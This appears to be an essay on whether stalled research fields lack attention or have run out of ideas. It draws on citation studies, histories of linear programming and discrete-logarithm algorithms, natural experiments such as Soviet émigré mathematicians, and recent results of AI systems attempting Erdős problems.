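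Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. Authors therefore tie their work to those papers, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to be published or read. New ideas also compete with each other, so none gets enough attention to spread gradually. In small fields, papers that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, such papers typically took less than a year, too little time for researchers to have found them through other papers' reference lists.

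In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers had a positive disruption score, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000. R can't explain this difference, because it changes the size of the score but not its sign. Missing references and longer reference lists could still explain it.

Fixed citations are compatible with exhaustion as well as with overcrowding. Fields usually grow as they get older, and a field with few new ideas would keep citing its old ones. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes.

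Theoretical computer science belongs to "Computer Science, Theory & Methods", one of the ten largest subjects in the study. But few papers a year deal with the exponential base of the travelling salesman problem, and a specialist can read them all. Chu and Evans note that progress may happen within narrower fields than the subjects they examined. Overcrowding is a more plausible cause of a slowdown in machine learning than in such a small specialty, although the specialty can still suffer if the wider community ignores its results.

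### Rewards that discourage exploration

Bhattacharya and Packalen explain how a field can neglect new ideas while its number of researchers stays the same or grows. Their model divides the life of an idea into exploration, breakthrough and incremental advance. Few people work on an idea during exploration, so this early work attracts few citations, but the breakthrough depends on it. Once an idea is established, many researchers work on it and cite each other. If universities hire and promote people for their citations, scientists do better by joining a crowded topic than by exploring a new one. Breakthroughs then become rarer, even though many ideas remain.

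CRISPR, now a method for editing genes, shows how long exploration can take. Scientists first noticed the underlying DNA pattern in 1987 and spent about twenty years finding out where it occurred and what it did. Dozens contributed, mostly with little recognition, before others turned it into a tool. Bhattacharya and Packalen also cite research by Pierre Azoulay and co-authors on a funding scheme that tolerated early failures and led to 97% more breakthrough papers.

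A field can stall because its researchers concentrate on one technique, and author counts can't detect this. This explanation fits the slow decades of matrix multiplication, when the laser method produced every improvement. But researchers may have tried other techniques, failed, and published nothing. In that case, the field explored more than its papers show, and the new approach was hard to find.

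The examples from biology have the opposite problem, because they include only exploration that eventually succeeded. A fair test would also count studies of obscure bacteria and DNA patterns that produced nothing useful. Citation-based evaluation also spread across all of science, so it can't by itself explain why one field stalled while another sped up. Explaining the difference would require evidence that citations mattered more for careers in the stalled field, or that its promising ideas needed more exploration.

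Algorithms research may be less exposed to this pressure in one respect. A researcher who beats a famous record can prove it, and specialists will notice even if the method is unfamiliar. Years of work on an unusual method that hasn't yet beaten a record are harder to reward. An analyst could look for this problem by checking how many papers introduce a technique new to the field and how long the same researchers keep working on it.

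### Scientific bubbles

Sometimes a field loses attention because it had received too much. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) compares such cases to financial bubbles. Its main example is the research of Piero Anversa, who claimed that stem cells could repair damaged hearts. A 2002 paper from his group got more than half of its 887 citations within five years. Other laboratories could not reproduce the early findings, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and an affiliated hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of false or fabricated data. By contrast, a 2000 paper that helped found cancer immunotherapy got only 11.6% of its 2,469 citations in the first five years, and over time it reached increasingly distant groups of researchers.

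Kang and colleagues then tested whether this kind of spread predicts a field's future. They studied 28,504 biomedical subfields, each built around a paper by a leading scientist. They measured how far the researchers citing a subfield were from those working in it, based on past collaborations and the subjects of their papers. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations fell unusually sharply over two years and stayed low, which happened in 4,480 subfields.

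Subfields that drew most of their citations from nearby researchers were more likely to collapse. After twenty years, 77.5% of the tenth with the least social spread had avoided a collapse, compared with 90.9% of the tenth with the most. The difference is modest, and because most subfields with low spread survived, treating low spread as a warning sign would produce many false alarms.

The results are a problem for simple versions of the attention explanation because citations to the collapsed subfields had been unusually high before they fell, so some of the lost attention was probably a correction. An analyst who measures effort from the peak of a boom will overstate how much useful attention the field lost, so it is safer to also compare current effort with its level before the boom.

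New grants also don't prove that specialists still believe in a field's ideas, because funding can continue after they have lost confidence. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields still had papers acknowledging new grants after the collapse, with a median of six grants by the end of 2019.

These findings may not carry over fully to algorithms. A correct proof stays correct when another group checks it, so failed replication can't burst a bubble in theory research, though a technique can still turn out to work on fewer problems than its supporters hoped. Limited spread is also normal for specialised theory, where the same few dozen people may write and cite most of the papers for decades. Kang and colleagues also measured citations, which can collapse while the best known methods keep improving.

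### Which signals separate the explanations

Four of the six signals can help separate the explanations. Moves to a booming field support the attention explanation if healthy neighbouring fields lost people at a similar rate. Partial results support it if the remaining authors still make gains of the usual size at the expected rate. Barrier results can establish that a technique is exhausted, especially when the record is already close to the barrier. An old result that leads to a new record proves that at least one idea remained, but not that neglect was why nobody had found it.

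The share of first-time authors, the age of cited work, the disruption index and the concentration of citations on famous papers mostly describe a decline rather than explain it. They can change whether a field has lost researchers' attention or exhausted its ideas. They can also change because of retirement rules, reference lists and database errors.

Researchers developed the citation measures to compare papers, patents and whole areas of science that have no common unit of progress. Algorithmic fields rarely need them, because running times and tests of old and new solvers measure progress directly. The measures can still be applied to algorithms, and Wu and colleagues list a study that used the wording of papers to find declining disruptiveness in work on MOEA/D, a family of optimisation algorithms. But a change in wording can't show whether the algorithms stopped improving.

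A small field's publication record is more useful when someone reads the papers behind its improvements. For each improvement, an analyst can note the technique, the authors' previous field, the size of the gain and the age of the oldest result it depends on. Ten improvements would be too few for a reliable average disruption index, but they could show whether the field kept refining one method or kept finding new ones.

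## Cases where effort changed for outside reasons

Natural experiments, in which research effort changed for outside reasons, give some evidence of what more researchers, or different ones, would have found. A field's publication record can't show this. For example, many mathematicians emigrated when the Soviet Union collapsed, for reasons other than the exhaustion of their subjects. If a stalled field's results improve after such an influx, lost attention becomes a more likely explanation for the stall, but if effort rises a lot and results don't improve, exhaustion becomes more likely.

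Natural experiments can still mislead, because newcomers bring ideas as well as labour, and a new method can make a field easier and more popular at once.

A comparison group helps separate the effect of newcomers from other influences. Suppose a field's output rises by 10% after newcomers arrive, while output in similar fields without newcomers rises by 8%. The newcomers then account for about 2 percentage points of the increase. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

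All four cases below are imperfect experiments. The Soviet collapse and the deaths of leading scientists had little to do with the prospects of the fields they affected, but the studies of them measured papers and citations instead of progress. Linear programming and discrete logarithms have precise measures of progress, but in both fields a new idea arrived along with the extra effort.

### Linear programming after 1984

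The limits in a linear program enclose a many-sided shape, and if a best plan exists, one normally lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges and stops when no neighbouring corner is better.

Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, recalls a general feeling in the mid-1980s that linear programming software had reached "a final level of maturity". Its basic algorithms had hardly changed since the early 1970s, though users had not lost interest. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes the 1970s as the decade when interest in optimization flowered and people found many new applications.

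In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a linear programming method that moves through the inside of the shape formed by the possible plans instead of following its edges. It had a good worst-case bound and worked in practice. AT&T tried to sell a system based on it, with little success. Other researchers noticed a connection with older work by Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick on barrier methods, which keep the plan away from the boundary by adding a penalty that grows as the plan approaches it. They combined the two lines of work into the barrier algorithms that commercial solvers adopted.

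The new competitor also revived research on the simplex method. Bixby partly credits this revival for the early development of CPLEX, a commercial solver first released in 1988. The dual simplex method, a variant Carlton Lemke proposed in 1954, gained the most. For decades, solvers had used it almost exclusively to update a solution after a small change to the problem. Around 1990, developers turned it into a general-purpose method, and by 2012 the original simplex method was rarely the fastest option.

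The table compares the gains from better software with those from faster computers. It includes integer programming, where the largest single jump came later.

| Problem | Period | Speedup from software | Speedup from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 |
| Integer programming, CPLEX only | 1991–2007 | more than 29,000 | excluded by the test |
| Integer programming, to 2015 | 1991–2015 | 780,000 | 570,000 (from 1993) |

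The first two rows come from Bixby, who worked on CPLEX and later on its rival Gurobi, and the third from *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015). Software and hardware together made linear programming about 5.3 million times faster, and software accounts for slightly more than half of that speedup on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 43,000 that Sherry and Thompson cite for one production-planning model was therefore well above average.

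The factor of 3,300 includes gains from the barrier algorithm, which solvers did not have before Karmarkar, as well as from the simplex method. Bixby ran the barrier algorithm and both versions of the simplex method on each problem and counted only the fastest.

The history of the dual simplex method is good evidence for the attention explanation. The basic idea was thirty years old, experts thought the field was mature, and developers found large improvements once they had a reason to look. But Karmarkar's paper changed the field's prospects as well as its popularity, and better computers let developers test ideas on larger problems. Bixby doesn't count the people who worked on the simplex method before and after 1984, so nobody can calculate from his account how much progress each additional researcher brought.

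The surge also ended. Speed had grown by a factor of 3,300 in sixteen years, doubling about every 16 months. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004, even though slow linear programs were holding up about 2% of real integer problems. Erdil and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years for 1998–2018, a period when the number of authors more than quadrupled. The two doubling times come from different tests, but rising difficulty would slow progress in this way even as the number of authors grew. Lost attention therefore explains the slowdown after 2004 poorly, though it helps explain why the simplex method stood still before 1984.

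### The integer-programming backlog

An integer-programming solver can use a method called branch and bound. It first ignores the requirement for whole numbers and solves the linear program. If the answer includes 2.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one version with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, then repeats the process on each. It discards a version when even the fractional answer is worse than a whole-number plan it has already found.

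Cutting planes reduce splitting. Suppose x and y are whole numbers and 2x + 2y is at most 3. Then x + y is at most 1.5, and since the sum is a whole number, it is at most 1. Adding this tighter limit removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones.

The commercial solvers of the early 1970s relied on branch and bound, and Bixby reports that their basic methods stayed largely the same until the late 1990s. Over the same decades, theorists steadily published work on cutting planes and related methods. In the 1980s, two research teams modified commercial solvers to use such methods and solved real problems that had looked intractable, but neither demonstration led to a significant change in the products on sale.

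In 1998 the CPLEX developers set out to include as many unused ideas as possible in version 6.5. Bixby later ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 problems from industry and universities, using identical machines so that hardware would not affect the comparison. Version 6.5 was more than ten times as fast as version 6.0, the largest jump between any two versions. A similar chart in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog".

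On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold gain accounts for a little over a fifth of CPLEX's progress between 1991 and 2007. The maturing of the dual simplex method brought a gain of nearly 5.5 times, which accounts for another sixth. So the revival of linear programming also helped integer programming, which requires solving many linear programs.

The total of 29,000 is less certain than the single jump. Bixby multiplied the gains between successive versions instead of comparing the first version directly with the last. He also stopped each run after 30,000 seconds and counted any unsolved problem as taking that long. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this made the early, weaker versions look better than they were, so the total is probably too low.

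Bixby may overstate how completely the industry had ignored the theory. *The Age of Optimization*, a 1994 article, attributes at least a tenfold improvement to the theory behind cutting planes combined with methods for simplifying problems in advance, and says that inexpensive commercial software already included these advances. Some of the backlog had therefore reached users before 1998, at least in some products, though this doesn't affect the measured jump in CPLEX.

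The backlog is strong evidence for one form of the attention explanation, because good ideas were in print and the leading software did not use them. But the case is not a natural experiment, because the developers increased their effort after seeing how promising the ideas were. The field lacked people who would build the theory into general-purpose software, a shortage that a count of authors would have missed because theorists kept publishing throughout the period. Someone judging a practical field today can check for the same problem by comparing the methods in its journals with those in its leading programs.

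A backlog can produce a large gain only once, but integer programming kept improving afterwards. Gurobi 5.0, released in 2012, was 16 times as fast as the first release in 2009. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the progress of these solvers to decades of small improvements in many components rather than to any single technique.

### Discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic

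Dividing the powers of 2 by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5 and so on. The discrete logarithm of 5 is 4 because 5 is the fourth number in this list. Discrete logarithms are very hard to find when the numbers are large, and many encryption systems depend on this difficulty.

The same question exists in other finite number systems, called finite fields. In a field of small characteristic, the elements are polynomials whose coefficients come from a tiny set, such as 0 and 1 with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. The fastest algorithms work in three stages:

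1. Choose a set of small polynomials and search for products of them that are equal in the field. Each match gives an equation that connects their unknown logarithms.
2. Collect enough equations and solve them together.
3. Express the target as a product of small polynomials and add up their logarithms.

If the field's elements are n digits long, the running time of such an algorithm grows roughly like e^(n^α), ignoring smaller terms. Doubling n multiplies the exponent by 2^α, which is 1.41 when α is 1/2 and 1.26 when α is 1/3. In 1984 Don Coppersmith lowered α from 1/2 to 1/3. It stayed at 1/3 for 29 years, although researchers improved other parts of the formula.

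Interest in discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic grew from about 2000, after cryptographers discovered that pairings made new kinds of encryption possible. Pairings convert certain problems on elliptic curves into problems in finite fields. One of the new kinds of encryption lets a person's email address serve as the key for encrypting messages to them. Some of the fastest designs used fields of small characteristic, so their security depended on how hard discrete logarithms were to compute in those fields. Because the interest came from these applications and not from progress on the algorithms, this case is closer to a natural experiment than the linear programming case is.

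For twelve years, the additional interest led to larger computations but no lower α. In 2012 a Japanese team solved a 923-bit case with 252 processor cores in 148 days, or about 900,000 core-hours. In February 2013 Antoine Joux announced an algorithm with an α of 1/4. Faruk Göloğlu, Robert Granger, Gary McGuire and Jens Zumbrägel found a closely related approach at about the same time. By May, Joux had solved a 6,168-bit case in about 550 core-hours, but he had chosen a field with a convenient structure, so the two computations are not directly comparable. In June, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé presented an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than the formula allows for any α above 0. Their analysis relied on unproved assumptions that they had reason to believe.

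The new algorithms rely on the old fact that, in a field with q elements, the polynomial x^q − x is the product of x − a for every element a. When q is 3, for example, x³ − x = x(x − 1)(x − 2), with coefficients reduced to their remainders after division by 3. Earlier algorithms tried many polynomials and kept the few that broke into small factors. The new ones start with one known to factor this way and transform it to get many more. To find the logarithm of a large polynomial, the last of the 2013 algorithms repeatedly rewrites it in terms of polynomials about half its degree. A polynomial of degree 256 reaches degree 1 in eight steps, although the number of polynomials to handle multiplies at every step.

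The field's ideas were clearly not exhausted, since a far better algorithm was still undiscovered. It is less clear that increased attention led to the discovery. Joux had helped to start pairing-based cryptography in 2000, which suggests a link between the applications and the breakthrough. But the breakthrough depended on a particular idea and came only after more than a decade of higher interest. An analyst looking at the record in 2012 would probably have concluded that more attention had achieved little.

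The protection of internet traffic relies on the difficulty of two related problems, factoring large integers and finding discrete logarithms modulo a large prime, so researchers had at least as much reason to study them as to study small-characteristic fields. Researchers reached an α of 1/3 for both around 1990, and it had not fallen by the early 2020s. Nobody had found a counterpart of the old identity that works for ordinary integers. Attention may have been necessary for the 2013 breakthrough, but it was not sufficient. The breakthrough also depended heavily on the special structure of small-characteristic fields.

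### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from those in the West from 1922 until the Soviet Union collapsed, and the two groups came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Few people expected the collapse, so mathematicians on either side had not chosen their subjects with emigration in mind. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, the economists Borjas and Doran used the collapse to study what happens when researchers suddenly enter a subject.

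About 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them went to the United States, where some 29,400 mathematicians had been active. From 1992 to 2008, the newcomers published an average of 27 papers each, four times the American average. Their share of American papers reached about 12% in the ten most Soviet-dominated subjects and stayed below 4% in the ten most American ones.

Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects, then compared how output changed after 1992 for those with high and low overlap. By one of their measures, a mathematician with complete overlap published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with none. Over seventeen years, that is about 2.2 papers, or a third of the average American's output. The quarter with the most overlap also wrote about a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top tenth by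 citations. Those who wrote papers with émigrés avoided this loss but did not increase their number of highly cited papers.

The effect on total output was small. Judging by their careers before 1992, the Americans in the sample should have published about 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875, and the émigrés added 371, for a total of 9,245. This shortfall is too small to distinguish from chance.

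The influx of Soviet mathematicians is a weak test of additional effort because it changed who did the research more than how much research the country paid for. Total output hardly changed, which seems to count against the attention explanation, but the number of research jobs hardly changed either. Mathematics departments that award doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in the 1990–91 academic year and 6,147 four years later, while the leading 82 departments shrank. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to support Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. Younger Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' became much more likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing.

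The estimate of total output is also less precise for the longer period. Between 1992 and 2008, output including the émigrés was 284 papers a year above the prediction, with a standard error of 167. The 95% range runs from about 42 papers below the prediction to 610 above it. That range includes both zero, which would mean that the émigrés' papers only replaced American ones, and 432, the émigrés' entire yearly output, which would mean that they replaced none.

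Other parts of the study do show that useful ideas had gone unread. American publishers had translated Soviet journals since 1949, yet after the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans cited Soviet papers from before 1990 about 40% more often than the earlier trend would suggest. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked every American he thought might help. A Soviet visitor knew of a whole body of work on such problems. Researchers elsewhere had not exhausted these ideas, but they began using them only after contact with people who knew the work.

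The total number of papers can also stay flat while their quality changes. Borjas and Doran found slightly more total citations than they had predicted, but the difference was well within the margin of error. They also did not measure how quickly work on any mathematical problem advanced.

### Deaths of leading life scientists

A scientist's death is usually unrelated to how many ideas remain in their field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half were 61 or younger.

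They began with the papers each scientist had published as last-named author, usually the head of the laboratory, in the five years before death. An algorithm then grouped each paper with others on the same topic, using keywords, titles and abstracts but not citations. This produced 3,076 small subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, matched by journal, year, number of authors and other features.

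After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by 5.2%, which could be due to chance. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health also fell for collaborators and rose for everyone else. Papers by non-collaborators increased whether the death was sudden or followed a long illness, so the increase probably did not come from scientists arranging for successors before they died.

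The additional papers were also unusually influential. The table groups non-collaborators' papers by how often they were cited, compared with other papers from the same year.

| Rank by citations | Change in number of papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

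The changes in the lower three quarters are within the margin of error. The papers dealt with central questions in the subfield, but the growth came from papers that used ideas from elsewhere and cited no earlier work within the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues report in an earlier version of the study that many of the authors were new to the dead scientist's field.

Azoulay and colleagues find little sign that leading scientists had kept outsiders away through their power over grants or journals. They think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. After a leading scientist died, fewer outsiders entered the subfield if the scientist's former collaborators controlled funding or publication, or if the subfield was built around a narrow set of techniques.

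Among the four cases, these results most clearly support the claim that a field can have findable ideas its own members are not pursuing. They do not show that more researchers would have found those ideas, since the people doing the work changed but total activity barely did. Counting only papers or authors to measure effort would reveal almost none of this change.

The 8.6% is relative, though. Activity in both groups of subfields was falling by the time of the death, and it fell more slowly where a leading scientist had died, so outsiders mostly slowed a decline rather than creating a boom. They may also have left other subfields to do it. Highly cited papers do not necessarily lead to better treatments or more accurate theories, and algorithms research has no close equivalent of a large biology laboratory with a dominant head. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to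 fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, with its very small teams.

### Revivals that found nothing

People write about the revival of the simplex method because it succeeded. If developers had spent five years on it and improved it by 10%, no one would have written about the revival. Suppose outside events bring new researchers to twenty stalled fields, and three of those fields then have a breakthrough. Someone who reads published histories of revivals will hear about the three and may conclude that stalled fields usually recover when people return to them, though only 15% did in this example.

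Linear programming, the integer backlog and small-characteristic discrete logarithms are famous for their results, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. The studies of Soviet mathematicians and of scientists' deaths largely avoid this bias because they started from an event and measured what followed, whether or not it was interesting.

An analyst can follow the safer approach by choosing one outside event and listing the fields it affected before looking at their results. For example, the growth of public-key cryptography from the late 1970s made four computational problems far more important. Three of them are described above, and of those three, only small-characteristic discrete logarithms had a breakthrough between about 1990 and the early 2020s.

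Interest in the fourth problem, discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, has led to little progress. Cryptographers proposed these curves for encryption in 1985. In the early 2020s, the best known attack on a well-chosen curve with N points still took about √N steps on an ordinary computer, the same growth rate as a general method that John Pollard published in 1978. A typical curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so the attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. In 2004 Igor Semaev suggested a way to apply the three-stage approach to elliptic curves, which led to faster attacks on some unusual curves but not on those in common use. Bitcoin has used one of the common curves since 2009, which gives people a large financial incentive to find a faster attack. However, the incentive doesn't show how much effort people have made, and someone who found a faster attack might keep it secret.

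Linear programming has also had failed revivals. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method, which encloses the best plan in a series of shrinking ellipsoids, solves every linear program in polynomial time. The result mattered in theory, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* records that serious attempts to make the method fast in practice all failed. Karmarkar's method appeared five years later and worked in practice. Anyone who dismissed new polynomial-time methods because the first had failed would have given up too early.

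A change in computer hardware later renewed interest in making the simplex method parallel. When individual processors stopped getting much faster, manufacturers put several cores on each chip instead. This gave solver developers a strong reason to spread their algorithms over many cores, unrelated to how promising any algorithm was. According to Bixby, they parallelised barrier algorithms very effectively but had essentially no success with the simplex method. Each simplex move to a new corner depends on the one before, which leaves little work to share among cores.

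This failure also limits barrier algorithms, because commercial solvers finish them with a simplex calculation that moves the answer to a corner. If the barrier stage takes 90 seconds and the simplex calculation takes 10, making the barrier stage ten times faster reduces the total from 100 seconds to 19, more than half of which is the simplex calculation.

Bixby doesn't report how many people tried to parallelise the simplex method, so this is weaker evidence than a study that measured effort would be. It also concerns one technique, not linear programming as a whole. Developers have since turned to first-order methods, which take many simple steps that graphics processors can carry out in parallel. At moderate accuracy, the first-order solver in *cuPDLPx* (2025) was three to four times as fast as its predecessor, or 6.8 times as fast if another program simplified the problems first.

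## AI attempts on neglected and well-studied problems

AI systems can now attempt hundreds of open problems within days, which gives researchers another way to vary the effort a problem receives. Human researchers took years to revive methods such as the simplex method, and most failed revivals left no record. When researchers run an AI system on a fixed list of problems, the results include failures as well as successes, provided the researchers report them all.

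If a problem stayed open because hardly anyone worked on it, an AI solver that knows the standard methods should have a good chance of solving it, even without much originality. The same solver should usually fail on a problem that many experts have worked on for decades, because they have probably tried those methods. The attention explanation therefore predicts many solutions to neglected problems and few to well-studied ones. If neglected problems are instead open because good ideas are scarce, the solver should fail on both kinds.

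The best records of AI attempts concern the problems of Paul Erdős, a leading twentieth-century number theorist and combinatorialist who posed questions of every level of difficulty. Only part of this evidence carries over from mathematics to algorithms. Both fields judge a result by its proof, and neither needs a laboratory. But almost every Erdős conjecture can be either proved or refuted, so a solver that can try both is looking for something that exists. A travelling salesman algorithm whose exponential running time has a base below 2 may not exist, and nobody knows how to prove that it doesn't, so a failed search for an algorithm is harder to interpret.

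Textbook algorithm problems also resemble the well-studied Erdős problems more than the obscure ones. Results on obscure problems are a better guide to the variants and special cases that few algorithm specialists have examined.

### Sweeps of problems listed as open

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on the 700 problems then listed as open in Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems. A problem can be listed as open even if nobody has tried to solve it. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025), the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

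Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how few of the answers survived checking:

1. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct.
2. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.
3. Of the 63, 50 answered a misread or badly worded question. Only 13 addressed the intended one.

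Five of the 13 answers pointed to solutions already in the literature, three reproduced solutions that the team later found there, and five seemed to be new. Three of the new ones settled only part of a problem. The team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. The answer to problem #1089 appears in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, which was apparently written without knowledge that Erdős had asked the question.

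Feng and colleagues conclude that these 13 problems were open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. This supports the attention explanation for the 13, though it is much weaker evidence about the other 687. The explanation predicts many easy solutions, but the 700 attempts produced only five new ones (0.7%). However, the team did not have time to review the 488 answers the checker rejected, and a better system might have solved more.

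Other early successes also used known methods. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first recognised case of an AI system solving by itself an Erdős problem for which no earlier solution could be found. Kevin Barreto, who announced the proof, stresses in Feng and colleagues' paper that it closely follows earlier human arguments.

Another Google DeepMind sweep used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a search agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that contributors to a public collection had translated into Lean, and it resolved nine (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checked proof doesn't establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem. *FrontierMath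 Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that the 353 statements included variants and separate parts of the same problem. The nine belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four.

Nobody had sorted the 353 statements by difficulty or prior effort, so the nine successes are poor evidence about neglect. Failures in such sweeps can also have mundane causes. The prover in *h1* (2026) failed in all 16 attempts at #125 because the Lean software timed out. That problem was one of the four that the DeepMind agent had resolved.

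In *Bolzano*, a larger study that included algorithms, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract about 3,800 open questions from papers in combinatorics and theoretical computer science. Their system then worked on each question without human guidance. They estimate that it solved 214, or 5.6%, but this estimate relies partly on other models' assessments of the answers.

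They report only confirmed results for one collection, 420 questions from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed four answers. One is an algorithm that reads a network of n points once and detects two hidden groups in which every point of one is linked to every point of the other. When each group has at least about n^(2/3) points, the algorithm needs memory proportional only to log n, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

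The paper that raised this question appeared in 2026, and its authors had confirmed the answer by July, so few people can have worked on the question in between. The result shows that an AI system can quickly answer a new question, but a question only months old hasn't stalled.

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues describe a similar case in optimization. Gradient descent finds a low point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper examined how large the steps can be if no step may lower the function more than the one before. The researchers knew of no earlier work on this question. Their first version proved that this property holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and that it can fail above 1.75/L. Given that version, GPT-5 Pro raised the guarantee to 1.5/L in under 18 minutes. The researchers had already reached 1.75/L in a second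 version, which the model had not seen. Bubeck, who ran the experiment, estimates that most experts would have needed a few days to reach 1.5/L.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen for difficulty

To test AI systems on well-studied problems, Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most have received a great deal of attention in recent decades.

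Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. They worked without human help or internet access but could search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

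Astra's real prices were about twice the assumed ones, so its attempts could cost well over $300. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of #1.

They then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. In total, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures. The last column of the table gives their first impression of how many different arguments it found.

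| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | How tightly can n whole numbers be packed if no two subsets have the same sum? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| #74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is almost two-colourable? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| #126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
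| #548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| #571 | Does every rational growth rate in a certain range occur for networks that avoid some pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

On 56 of the other conjectures, 172 attempts all failed. This low success rate fits the prediction that cheap effort rarely solves well-studied problems.

However, one of the successes shows that experts can miss a short argument for decades. Problem #548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962. Specialists had proved it in many special cases. Astra's proof adds up the links from the first point to later points across every possible ordering of a network's n points. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if the network lacks some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. So m is at most (k − 2)n/2,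 and any network with more links must contain every such tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

Problem #126 may have received less effort than its place on the list suggests, given that three separate proofs by Astra, all fairly short and elementary, improve a bound from 1934. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that year that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n. Astra's proofs raise this to n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2).

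### What repeated attempts add

The original benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture resolved. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved. The average rose partly because some of the money went to solving #74 and #126 again.

The 12 solutions to #1, #74 and #126 contained only seven distinct arguments. The failures probably overlap as well, so 172 failed attempts by one model are weaker evidence than failures by 172 researchers with different training. Zámečník and colleagues give a similar warning about their own system, which runs several copies of a model in parallel from the same starting point. In the growth equation, such duplication lowers λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to more effort at one time.

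Despite the failures, Astra may be able to solve some of the 56 conjectures. It solved #548 and #571 once each in three attempts. A conjecture that it solves a third of the time would go unsolved in all three attempts about 30% of the time. If Astra solved two such conjectures, it probably missed about one more, so repeating the same attempts probably wouldn't solve many of the rest.

### Famous problems and neglected directions

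Bloom previously criticised using his database to measure AI progress because its problems vary so much in difficulty and prior effort. He writes that many of the problems AI systems solved were obscure and forgotten until his website popularised them, and that straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them.

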